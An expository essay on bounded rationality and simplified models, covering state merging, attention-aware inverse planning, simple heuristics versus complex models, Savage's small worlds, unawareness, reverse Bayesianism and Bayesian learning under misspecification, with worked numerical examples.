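An agent can safely merge two states if every action is worth the same in both, assuming it acts as well as possible afterwards. It isn't enough for the states to be equally good. Suppose two junctions in a maze are both five steps from the exit, but the agent has to turn left at one and right at the other. An agent that merged them would not know which way to turn.

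Calculating what every action is worth means solving the task first, so this rule is also hard to use. Under a stricter rule, called bisimulation, the agent compares states one step at a time. It merges two states only if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and the same chance of moving to each group of merged states. Merging such states doesn't make the agent's choices any worse as long as its rewards stay the same, but many tasks have few states this similar.

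An agent that only takes certain actions can simplify its model much further. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example that works like a coin in a closed box. On each turn, the agent either tosses the coin or leaves it alone, and then gets a report, sometimes wrong, of which side is up.

Suppose reports are right 80% of the time. After one report of heads, the coin is 80% likely to show heads. If the agent leaves the coin alone, a second report of heads raises this to 94% and a third to 98%. The agent could leave the coin alone for any number of turns, and each level of confidence leads to different predictions, so a model that covers everything the agent might do needs infinitely many states.

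Now suppose the agent has a fixed habit of leaving the coin alone once, or sometimes twice, after each toss before tossing it again. Long runs of reports about the same toss never occur, and Baltieri and colleagues show that a model with six states is enough. Five states cover everything that happens under the habit. The sixth stands for "no prediction", and the model enters it whenever the agent considers an action it would not normally take at that point.

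If the agent changes its habit and leaves the coin alone a third time, the small model can't predict the next report. The agent also can't use the model to decide whether to change the habit, because that would require predictions about actions outside the habit. The taxi network trained only on shortest routes had a similar weakness. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a compact model learned from an agent's own behaviour may describe how the agent and its surroundings usually interact, rather than how the surroundings would respond to something new.

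### Working out what someone overlooked

If people plan with construals, their actions reveal what they noticed as well as what they want. Someone who takes the short route and bumps into X may have overlooked it. An observer who assumed they had noticed everything would conclude that they prefer bumping into X to taking the clear route, which is 3 steps longer.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for working out goals from behaviour, usually relies on this assumption. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) instead take the goals as known and work out what the agent tends to overlook. They start from the value of representation and add a bias for or against noticing each kind of object. For example, a driver from a warm region may overlook ice. They then find the biases that make the observed behaviour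 most likely.

The first test of the method used a small driving game. Drivers earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice had no penalty of its own, but a car on ice had a 40% chance of slipping sideways, possibly into something else. The method could estimate biases about ice and cones well from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers. It was less accurate about parked cars. The penalty for hitting one was so large that even drivers biased against noticing parked cars usually paid attention to them, so the bias had little effect on what they did.

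Banerjee and colleagues also applied inverse reinforcement learning to a simulated driver that tended to overlook ice. They let the method account for the behaviour by giving the driver a reward for driving on ice. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the inferred driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. It also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In this case, no reward available to the method reproduced the effect of overlooking the ice.

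The attention-based method also worked in a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. It needed about 12 minutes of driving to estimate each simulated driver's biases, such as a tendency to notice vehicles heading in a particular direction.

Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human drivers. Their simulated drivers chose what to notice only once, at the start of each scene, whereas real drivers keep shifting their attention. The method also depends on knowing the driver's goals. A driver who goes onto ice may not have seen it or may not mind the risk, and an observer who knows neither their goals nor their habits of attention would have to infer both from the same behaviour.

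## When a simple rule beats a fuller model

In the maze example, an agent forgot an obstacle when the effort of remembering it outweighed the steps saved by knowing about it. If remembering took no effort, the agent would have had no reason to forget anything.

A simple rule can also be useful when effort doesn't matter, because it sometimes predicts better than a fuller model. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) distinguish two reasons for using simple rules. One is an accuracy-effort trade-off, in which people accept somewhat worse predictions in return for less work. The other is a less-is-more effect, in which extra information or calculation makes predictions worse beyond some point, so the simpler method is better even for someone with unlimited time. The less-is-more effect seems to contradict the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that people should use all the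 available evidence when estimating a probability, and the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that it is irrational to leave observations unused.

### Bias and variance

Suppose an agent has to guess a quantity whose true value is 1, using noisy measurements with a standard deviation of 3. One method ignores the measurements and always guesses 0, which gives a squared error of 1. Another method averages n measurements, which gives an expected squared error of 9/n. That is 9 after one measurement, 2.25 after four and 1 after nine. The fixed guess is better with fewer than nine measurements, ties with the average at nine, and is worse with more.

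Statisticians explain such results by splitting a method's expected error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the true value and a method's average guess across all possible samples. Variance measures how much the guesses differ from sample to sample. Noise is the unpredictable part of a new observation, and it is zero here because the agent is guessing the true value itself. The fixed guess has a squared bias of 1 and no variance, while the sample average has no bias and a variance of 9/n.

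Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days. Each added degree let the curve bend more often and fit the sampled days more closely. But a fairly simple curve, of degree 4, predicted new observations best. The more complex curves overfitted, meaning they matched accidents of the sample as well as the underlying pattern.

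They then showed that a model known to be wrong can predict better than one that could match the true pattern. They invented a place whose true temperature pattern had degree 3. A degree-2 curve cannot match that pattern, but when fitted to 30 noisy observations it made better predictions than a degree-10 curve, which can.

### Deciding on one good reason

Take-the-best is a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores part of the available information. It judges which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses yes-or-no clues, or cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it gives an answer. If only one city has a top team in 50 known pairs, and that city is the larger one in 43 of them, the validity is 43/50, or 86%. The rule has three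 steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that differs between the two cities.
3. Choose the city that this cue favours, and ignore all the other cues.

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression and tallying on 20 real datasets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. Multiple regression is a standard statistical method that weights the cues so that together they fit the known cases as closely as possible. Tallying counts how many cues favour each option. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as writing scores. The researchers fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest.

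Regression fitted the known cases best but was the least accurate on new ones:

| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 68% |

The differences are small, and surprising mainly because experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

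Take-the-best seems to succeed because it ignores how cues overlap. A more careful version ranks each cue by how well it does on the pairs that earlier cues leave undecided. This version fits known cases better, but on the city problem it predicted worse than take-the-best and about as well as several machine-learning methods that also account for overlap. It ranks later cues using fewer and fewer pairs, so their ranking varies more from sample to sample.

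More data can reverse the result. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed one of the 20 datasets, which covered house prices. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

### Dividing money equally

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how to divide money among investments to get the best balance of return and risk. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, he split his own retirement savings equally among his investments.

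DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested equal division against 14 models on seven datasets of monthly returns. The models included Markowitz's and several designed to cope with errors in the estimates. The researchers typically fitted each model to ten years of data, used it to choose a portfolio for the next month, then moved the ten-year window forward by a month and repeated the process. No model was consistently better than equal division on the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk), the certainty equivalent (the risk-free return that an investor would find equally attractive), or the amount of trading needed.

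For 25 assets, Markowitz's model needs estimates of 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which describe how each pair of assets moves together. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, for assets resembling US stocks, the model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. In practice, investors use five or ten years of data.

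The 2006 draft *1/N* includes an example of how much harm a small estimation error can do. Two assets have the same risk and an expected return of 8% each, and their correlation is 0.99, so they move almost exactly together. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If an investor wrongly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the model's best portfolio puts 635% of the money into it, paid for by selling short 535% in the second. Dividing the money equally avoids this error because it uses no estimates.

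DeMiguel and colleagues proposed dividing money equally among assets as a benchmark for other models, and did not recommend investing that way. Their simulations suggest that optimisation does better when there is a long record of returns, when there are few assets, and when the truly best portfolio is much better than an equal split.

In *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat equal division in every dataset, but more strategies than in the original study beat it in some datasets. On a set of industry portfolios, Markowitz's model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.06 and equal division had 0.22. On a set of 24 assets, Markowitz's model had the higher ratio, 0.42 compared with 0.19, but its certainty equivalent was still lower. These results support equal division as a default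 for investors with short records, but they don't show that it is the best portfolio.

### Last week's flu

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu. Its engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries. After it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, they raised the number to about 160. The new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and Google closed the service in 2015.

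*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses one data point. The rule predicts that the share of doctor visits that are flu-related will be the same this week as last week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

That comparison used the final official figures, which would not have been available at the time of prediction. With the figures as first published, the rule still had a lower error than the fuller model, 0.27 against 0.42. But a simple regression that adjusted last week's figure using two estimated numbers had an even lower error of 0.24.

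The study is better evidence for using the latest official figure than for simplicity in general. Google's model relied on searches, which people also make out of curiosity when flu is in the news, so the two methods used different information. Another rule, as simple as the successful one, uses only the figure from a year earlier. Its error was 0.73, much worse than that of Google's model.

### Fitting the rule to the environment

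Researchers who study ecological rationality, the fit between a rule and its environment, ask where a given rule will succeed and where it will fail. They have answers for the rules above, although most are rough:

| Rule | What it ignores | Where it tends to do well | Where a fuller model tends to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | All but one of the cues that differ, and overlap between cues | Few or noisy observations, overlapping cues | Many observations |
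| Tallying | How much each cue matters | Outcomes that are hard to predict, ten or fewer cases per cue, overlapping cues | Many observations and cues of very different importance |
| Equal division | All past returns | Many assets and a short record | Few assets, a long record and a lot to gain |
| Same as last week | Everything before last week | Sudden changes that then last for several weeks | Stable patterns that repeat |

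Take-the-best loses nothing by ignoring cues if each cue outweighs all the later ones combined and the agent knows the right order. Suppose the correct weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first outweighs the other three together, since 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. A model that adds up all the weighted cues will therefore always choose the option favored by the first cue that differs between the options. Gigerenzer and Brighton simulated an environment of this kind with unrelated cues, where the rule had to learn the order from samples. The more careful version of take-the-best predicted better there, so low bias was not enough to make the simple rule the better predictor.

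Katsikopoulos and colleagues make a broader claim, the unstable-world principle. It holds that simple rules tend to work well when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways, while complex methods tend to work well when conditions are stable, as in chess or face recognition. The swine flu fits this principle because it broke out in summer, when years of data suggested there would be little flu. The principle is a useful rule of thumb, but an agent often can't tell how stable its world is until conditions change.

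Animals use simple rules too. The ant *Temnothorax albipennis* nests in narrow cracks in rock, and a scout has to judge whether a crack is big enough for the colony. The scout walks around inside on an irregular path for a fixed time, leaving a scent trail, and then goes away. Later it returns, walks a different path, and judges the size by how often it crosses the old trail. If the two paths have lengths L₁ and L₂ and spread evenly over a floor of area A, the expected number of crossings is

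2L₁L₂ / (πA).

Halving the area therefore doubles the crossings. Experiments found 1.96 times as many in nests of half the size. The ant doesn't need to know the shape of the nest, but it would misjudge the area if it walked much further on some visits than on others or stayed in one corner.

### Simple rules as extreme assumptions

Parpart and colleagues argue that ignoring information is never an agent's best option. They think simple rules beat fuller models only because those models use the information badly.

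The measurement example shows why. The agent doesn't have to choose between ignoring the average and trusting it completely. It can multiply the average by n/(n + 9), which gives a guess somewhere between 0 and the average. This is what a Bayesian agent would do if, before measuring anything, it expected a value near 0, give or take about 1. The expected squared errors are as follows:

| Measurements | Always guess 0 | Average | Compromise |
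|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The compromise is always best. An agent certain beforehand that the value was 0 would ignore every measurement, and one with no prior expectation would use the plain average, so the two original methods are the extreme cases of a single Bayesian method.

Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases in the same sense. For tallying, they start with regression and add a prior belief that each cue's weight is small, though its direction is known. Strengthening this belief shrinks all the weights towards zero and makes them more equal relative to one another. Only the relative weights matter when the agent compares two options, so an infinitely strong belief amounts to counting cues. A different prior, which reduces the influence of overlap between cues,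 leads to take-the-best.

They then tried priors of many strengths on the same 20 datasets on which simple rules had looked so good. In every dataset, and for every amount of training data, an intermediate strength predicted best. Ordinary regression also did better than tallying when both methods were given the direction of each cue in advance. Part of regression's earlier disadvantage therefore came from getting the direction of some cues wrong.

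This seems to explain why simple rules work. It also solves the puzzle about Carnap and Good, because extra evidence hurts only an agent that gives it too much weight. But the advantage of the compromise depends on a suitable prior. If the true value in the measurement example were 5 instead of 1, the same compromise would have an expected squared error of 6.5 after nine measurements, while the plain average's would still be 1. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian guarantee requires a correctly specified model, and that the intermediate models may be too hard for a brain to compute. An agent that can't tell which prior is suitable may still do well with a simple rule.

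Simple rules can also help build better models. *Robust priors for regularized regression* describes a method that first fits tallying or take-the-best to the data and then pulls the regression's weights towards that solution, instead of towards zero.

### Models with more parameters than data

A more serious challenge to the usual case for simplicity is that many neural networks with more parameters than data points predict very well. On the classical account, variance rises as a model gets more parameters, so these networks should overfit badly.

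*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) reviews this evidence. Ockham's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations. One of the paper's examples again uses curves fitted to data from a pattern of degree 3. A curve of degree 3 predicts well and one of degree 20 predicts badly, as the classical account says, but a curve of degree 1,000 predicts well again. Researchers call this double descent because the error falls, rises and then falls again as the curve gains parameters.

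The likely explanation lies in how computers fit such models. When a curve has just enough parameters to pass through every data point, only one curve fits, and it usually swings wildly between the points. With many more parameters, countless curves pass through all the points. Common fitting methods tend to produce a fairly smooth one, even without an explicit rule favouring smoothness. Dubova and colleagues call this implicit regularisation.

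Double descent refutes the assumption that variance always rises with the number of parameters, but not the split of error into bias, variance and noise, which is a mathematical identity. A model with a thousand parameters can be less sensitive to its sample than one with twenty, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's flexibility. Defenders of simplicity can say that large models succeed because of a hidden tendency to fit smooth curves. That may be true, but an agent that refused on principle to use large models would miss out on their accuracy.

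Large models also weaken the claim that small samples call for simple rules, since Dubova and colleagues argue that some very complex models can extract reliable information from few observations. But they find little evidence that complex models beat ones with a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will reoffend or how disadvantaged families will fare. It is still unclear how well the largest models perform in entirely new settings. Dubova and her colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, conclude that simplicity and complexity are both useful, depending on the problem and the purpose.

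### Who picks the rule?

An agent with plenty of records can test several rules on cases it has held back and keep the one that predicts best. An agent in a new environment can't do this because it has no such records. In the measurement example, if the true value were 0.5, always guessing 0 would be better until the 36th measurement. If the true value were 3, a single measurement would do as well as guessing 0. To know when to switch from guessing 0 to using the measurements, the agent would need to know roughly how large the value is, which is what it is trying to find out.

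Evolution sometimes determines which rule an agent uses, as it did for the ant. Memory can also determine it. Someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players can't compare their records, but can predict that the familiar one will win. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this rule predicted matches at Wimbledon in 2003 and 2005 at least as well as the official rankings did. They say that people mostly choose among rules unconsciously, and that researchers are far from understanding how.

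Another simple rule is for unfamiliar tasks, where the agent doesn't know which cues are most valid. The agent looks at cues in any order and stops when two of them favour the same option. This works well if looking at cues takes little time or effort. In experiments, many people used this rule while a task was new.

People's general preference for simple explanations is less reliable. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people tend to choose the simpler of two explanations for uncertain data, even in tasks where this makes them perform worse. Certain artificial neural networks did not have this habit.

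Knowledge of similar cases is probably the best guide to choosing between a simple rule and a fuller model. Dubova and colleagues compare a new, untested drug with aspirin. If most new drugs have no effect, it is sensible to assume this one has none until evidence shows otherwise. Aspirin is known to affect the body in several ways, so a model that allows for several side effects is likely to predict better. The simpler assumption is reasonable for the new drug only because people have already tested many others.

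## Small worlds and possibilities nobody has thought of

People who test a new drug may look for headaches and nausea and never think of an effect that takes twenty years to appear. Expected utility theory cannot account for that effect, because an agent can assign probabilities only to the states it has listed. Savage knew this and restricted his theory to problems where the list could be complete.

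### Look before you leap

A small world is a decision problem whose states, acts and consequences the agent can list in advance, so it can always plan for everything that might happen, which it can't do in a large world. Savage described this kind of planning with the proverb "look before you leap" and contrasted it with "cross that bridge when you come to it", which means leaving some matters until they arise. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, quotes Savage's remark that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" by the first proverb, even with a drastically shortened list of possibilities.

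Binmore explains the restriction by asking where an agent's probabilities come from. On his reading of Savage, the agent imagines every possible course of events and asks what it would believe after each one. The answers will probably conflict. A cook might put the chance that an egg is rotten at 5% now, 10% if it floats and 8% if it sinks. These can't all be right, because the present figure has to lie between the other two. The cook then revises the least trustworthy answers until they all fit together. After that, Bayes' rule is just a way of storing the results, since the cook can use it to recover every answer from one set of starting probabilities.

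This is possible only if the agent can go through all the evidence it might ever receive. Binmore complains that later Bayesians skipped this work. They start with some probabilities, apply Bayes' rule to whatever happens, and treat this as the whole of rational learning. But Savage's conditions guarantee only that an agent's beliefs are consistent, not that they are accurate. An agent that never worked out what a discovery would mean has good reason to reconsider its beliefs when the discovery is made. It would be unreasonable, for example, to expect Isaac Newton to have decided in advance what to believe if speeds near that of light turned out not to add up in the usual way.

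Binmore accepts Bayesian methods for games, whose rules list the possible moves, and for statistical problems where similar starting probabilities have worked before, but he rejects the claim that they are the only rational way to decide anything. A Bayesian can fairly ask what should replace Bayesian methods in a large world. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage spent the second half of his book on that question, and most people who know of the attempt consider it a failure.

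### When a short list misleads

Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs. Job A seems to be worth 7 and job B 6, so they plan to take A. They haven't considered that the firm offering job A might fail, which has a probability of 0.2.

| Job | Firm survives (0.8) | Firm fails (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −4 | 5.6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

With the longer list of states, B is better. A would be better only if the chance of failure were below one in six.

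In Savage's scheme, an outcome in a small world is a gamble in a more detailed one. "Job A" looked like an outcome worth 7 but was a gamble worth 5.6. Someone who had valued it at 5.6 from the start would have chosen correctly from the short list, so leaving out the possibility that the firm fails isn't a mistake in itself. But it is hard to arrive at 5.6 without thinking about that possibility.

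A short list can also distort probabilities. Suppose someone thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and can bet on either to win an umbrella. The umbrella is worth 3 to them in the rain and 1 in dry weather, so the bet on rain is worth 1.5 and the bet on dry weather 0.5. A model that treats "win an umbrella" as one outcome with one value can explain these values only by giving rain a probability of 75%. Savage realised that this could happen and called a small world with the wrong probabilities a pseudo-microcosm. Drechsler reports the statistician Glenn Shafer's objection that nobody can check for this error, because doing so requires a world described in unlimited detail.

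Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, worked out conditions under which the best choice in a small world is also part of the best choice for someone who has thought of everything. One condition concerns utility. If u₁ is the utility of what the agent has considered and u₂ the utility of everything else, total utility must have the form

u₁ + u₂ + k·u₁·u₂,

where k is a constant. The other condition is that the events the agent has considered are independent of the ones it hasn't. If k is zero, the agent doesn't need this second condition.

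For example, a homeowner deciding whether to buy flood insurance may not have thought about losing their job. If their attitude to risk doesn't depend on how much money they have, the utility condition holds. If floods and job losses are also independent, thinking about job losses wouldn't change the decision. But if a flood would close the homeowner's workplace, insurance is worth more than they realise. The choice between jobs A and B doesn't meet the utility condition, because the firm's failure changes the value of only one of them.

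Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent", and an agent can't tell whether they hold without thinking about the possibilities it left out. The conditions are more useful to an adviser who knows more than the agent, because mentioning further possibilities may improve the agent's decision when the conditions fail but otherwise only gives the agent more to work out.

### Searching through small models

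An agent that can't hold a large model might try many small ones in turn. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 2013) analyses an agent that forecasts a series of events and can work with only two models at a time. The agent forecasts with one model, compares it with another, and switches if the other is more probable given all the data so far. If one of the available models is correct, and the agent keeps coming back to every model, its forecasts eventually match those of the correct one.

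The agent has to remember all its past data to judge each new model. Laskey also considered an agent that compares two models only on data from a trial period of fixed length. This agent never settles on one model. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the agent compares the correct model with one that says 50%. If each trial lasts 10 tosses and the agent initially thought the models equally likely, it favors the wrong model in 35% of trials. With 100 tosses per trial, this falls to about 2%, but the agent takes ten times as long to drop a bad model.

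Laskey's search makes up for limited computing power, at least in the long run, but it doesn't help with a possibility that is missing from every model the agent could try.

### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

An agent faces risk when it knows the probabilities, as in roulette. It faces ambiguity when it knows the possible states but doesn't know enough to give each one a precise probability. Unawareness means not having thought of a possibility.

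The standard example of ambiguity comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or white" than on "red or white". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that the probability of black is below one third and the second implies that it is above.

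Binmore reports that he and his colleagues found very little of this aversion to ambiguity when they made the experiment more like a small world. Reducing participants' suspicion that the experimenter was manipulating the draw seemed to matter most. So some people who avoid the ambiguous bets may be worried about a possibility missing from the experimenter's list of states.

Being unaware of a possibility also differs from giving it a probability of zero. Someone who thinks an accident is impossible should be willing to bet any amount against it, while someone who hasn't thought of it has no opinion. A question such as "What if the power station floods?" may change the second person's plans without giving them any evidence. Drechsler's example is the nuclear meltdown that followed the 2011 tsunami in Japan. People knew that meltdowns could happen and would have given this one some probability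 if asked, but many would not have thought to include it among the possibilities.

### Making room for a discovery

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for revising probabilities after such a discovery. In their theory, a state specifies the consequence of each act, so two acts and two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, while discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8. Columbus discovered a new consequence when he looked for a sea route to India and found a continent. The inventors of option trading discovered new acts, which led to familiar gains and losses.

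An agent can also discover that an act leads to a consequence it already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They didn't know that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever.

In all these cases, Karni and Vierø's rule keeps the ratios of the old probabilities the same. Suppose an agent gives two states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then discovers a third and gives it 0.2. The old states share the remaining 0.8 in the same proportion as before, so their probabilities become 0.48 and 0.32. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism because Bayes' rule does the opposite when a state is ruled out. If the agent later rules out the third state, Bayes' rule returns the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

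They argue from preferences, assuming that a discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks two acts that differ only in the old states. For example, an agent that values every dollar equally is indifferent between winning $40 in the first state and $60 in the second, since 0.6 × 40 = 0.4 × 60. Neither bet pays anything in the new state, so if the agent is still indifferent after the discovery, the first state must still be 1.5 times as probable as the second. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) derives the same rule without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new state should get.

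The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that some discoveries should change the ratios. Suppose a shop owner sees an employee carrying stock out at night. The owner thinks that 5% of employees are dishonest, and that the chance of seeing this is 40% for a dishonest employee and 1% for an honest one. By Bayes' rule, the employee is dishonest with probability

0.0200 / (0.0200 + 0.0095) ≈ 0.68.

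A colleague then mentions that staff sometimes move stock to another branch at night, which had never occurred to the owner. If this possibility raises the chance of seeing an honest employee with stock to 10%, the probability of dishonesty falls to 0.0200 / (0.0200 + 0.0950) ≈ 0.17. Dishonesty goes from about twice as likely as honesty to about a fifth as likely.

A defender of the rule can say that the owner's old state was really "honest, with a reason I had thought of". Dishonesty is still about twice as likely as that state, and the new state, "honest and moving stock to another branch", now has 74% of the probability. This reply saves the rule but makes it less useful, because the owner has to decide which old states the discovery leaves unchanged before applying the rule, and the rule doesn't include a way to decide that.

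A discovery can also show that something the agent believed possible is impossible, and Valenzuela-Stookey extended Karni and Vierø's result to allow for this. Binmore would give a newly discovered event a range of probabilities rather than a single one. If the agent knows only that the event falls within an old state whose probability is 0.4, the event's probability could be anything from 0 to 0.4.

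### A place for "something else"

Since discoveries have surprised people before, an agent might reserve some probability for "something else". Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory in this way in *Awareness of Unawareness*. In their example, a patient chooses between an established medicine and a new one that did better in trials. Each medicine may succeed, fail or have an effect nobody has foreseen. This gives nine states, but only the four without an unforeseen effect fully describe what would happen.

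To see how this affects the choice, suppose success is worth 10 and failure 0, and the patient gives these probabilities:

| Medicine | Success | Failure | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| New | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the patient values "something else" at −20, the established medicine is better, at 6.8 compared with 6.0. At −5, the new one is better, at 7.50 compared with 6.95. Karni and Vierø show how an observer could infer this value from a person's choices, and they interpret it as fear of the unknown or excitement about it. But the patient's knowledge of the medicines doesn't determine what the value should be.

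It is also hard to learn about "something else". If the patient develops a rash, Bayes' rule requires the probability of a rash given that something unforeseen is happening, but an unspecified possibility gives no basis for estimating it. A discovery can also raise or lower the probability that more remains to be found. Karni and Vierø point out that each newly explored region of the Earth left fewer to explore, whereas discovering the structure of DNA revealed how much more there was to learn.

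Including "something else" is still better than assuming the list is complete, though it works better as a warning than as an entry in a calculation. It can give the patient a reason to be careful with the new medicine, and it covers effects the patient knows about but has forgotten to consider.

### Too many states to remember

An agent may also act as if a state didn't exist because it has too little memory to keep track of it. Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, applies Savage's terms to this problem but defines them differently. In his model, a world is small if it has few possible states compared with the number of states the agent's memory can be in, and big otherwise.

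The agent repeatedly guesses which state is true. After each guess it receives a noisy signal, which may change the condition of its memory, but it never finds out whether the guess was right. It chooses its method in advance, aiming to be right as often as possible in the long run. With unlimited memory, it would eventually learn the truth.

One of Leung's examples has three equally likely states and three memory conditions. Each signal points to one state, and the signal for the true state is I times as likely as each of the others. If the agent uses one memory condition for each state and always guesses the state that the latest signal pointed to, it is right with probability I/(I + 2).

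Alternatively, the agent could ignore the third state and use its memory for "confident in 1", "unsure" and "confident in 2". If it only rarely acts on a signal that contradicts a confident belief, it can be right with a probability close to I²/(1 + I²) when the true state is 1 or 2. It is always wrong when the true state is 3. Averaged over the three states, the two methods compare as follows:

| I | Right if it considers all three states | Right if it ignores one |
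|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43% | 46% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 71% | 64% |

Ignoring a state is therefore better when the signals are weak. Leung proved a similar result for larger worlds with an even number of states and the same number of memory conditions, comparing only methods that treat all the states they consider alike. With four states, the best such method ignores some of them if I is at most about 2.7. With eight states, the threshold is about 6.7. If the number of states stays fixed and memory keeps growing, the best method eventually ignores none.

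The states most worth ignoring are unlikely, unimportant or hard to tell apart from another state. Leung compares this with several known human biases. An employee confident in their own ability may blame every poor result on a teammate and never consider that they themselves are the weaker one. An investor may treat analysts' forecasts as independent when the analysts are copying one another.

In experiments, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found that people with lower cognitive ability were more likely to neglect such correlations, and that making the task extremely simple removed the bias. This fits Leung's account, but people might also neglect correlations because they have never thought of them. Leung's agent, by contrast, knows all the states when it chooses its method, including the ones it ignores.

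Limited memory can also keep people from agreeing. Leung describes two people with the same initial beliefs and goals, who see the same endless series of signals about which of three states is true. State 1 is the most likely at first, but states 2 and 3 are easier to tell apart. One person's memory has only one possible condition, so they can't learn anything and always guess state 1. The other person's memory has two, and they do best by ignoring state 1 and learning to distinguish 2 from 3. The two people never make the same guess, and when the true state is 1, only the person with less memory is right.

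## What learning does when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Leung's agents were always wrong when the true state was one they had ignored. Statisticians call a model misspecified when its hypotheses don't include the truth. An agent may have left the truth out on purpose or never thought of it. Either way, Bayes' rule can't add it, so more evidence can make the agent more certain of something false.

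### The closest hypothesis wins

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent believes that its chance of landing heads is either 0.3 or 0.6, and at first thinks these are equally likely. A head is twice as likely under 0.6 as under 0.3, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6. Each tail multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 0.6 are about 794 to 1, and after 200 tosses with 100 heads they are about 630,000 to 1.

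Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis fits. If P(y) is the true probability of an observation y and Q(y) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

summed over all possible observations. It is zero only if the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability, and it is infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that can happen. For the fair coin, the two hypotheses have these divergences:

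- 0.3: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087
- 0.6: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

On average, the logarithm of the odds grows by this difference, about 0.067, with each toss. Over 100 tosses, that growth adds up to about 6.7, which corresponds to the odds of roughly 800 to 1 given above.

The general result comes from *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966), which shows that under certain conditions an agent's beliefs end up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence and extends the result to models that no finite list of numbers can describe. The agent learns the truth if it is among the hypotheses, since its divergence is zero, and otherwise becomes just as certain of the closest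 hypothesis.

Learning can make an agent's decisions worse when even the hypothesis closest to the truth is not close enough. Consider a bet that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and so is worth $0.50. At first the agent values the bet at $0.45, the average of its two hypotheses, and would refuse to pay $0.55 for it. After a few hundred tosses it values the bet at almost $0.60, so it keeps paying $0.55 and loses an average of five cents each time, which it would have avoided if it had learned nothing.

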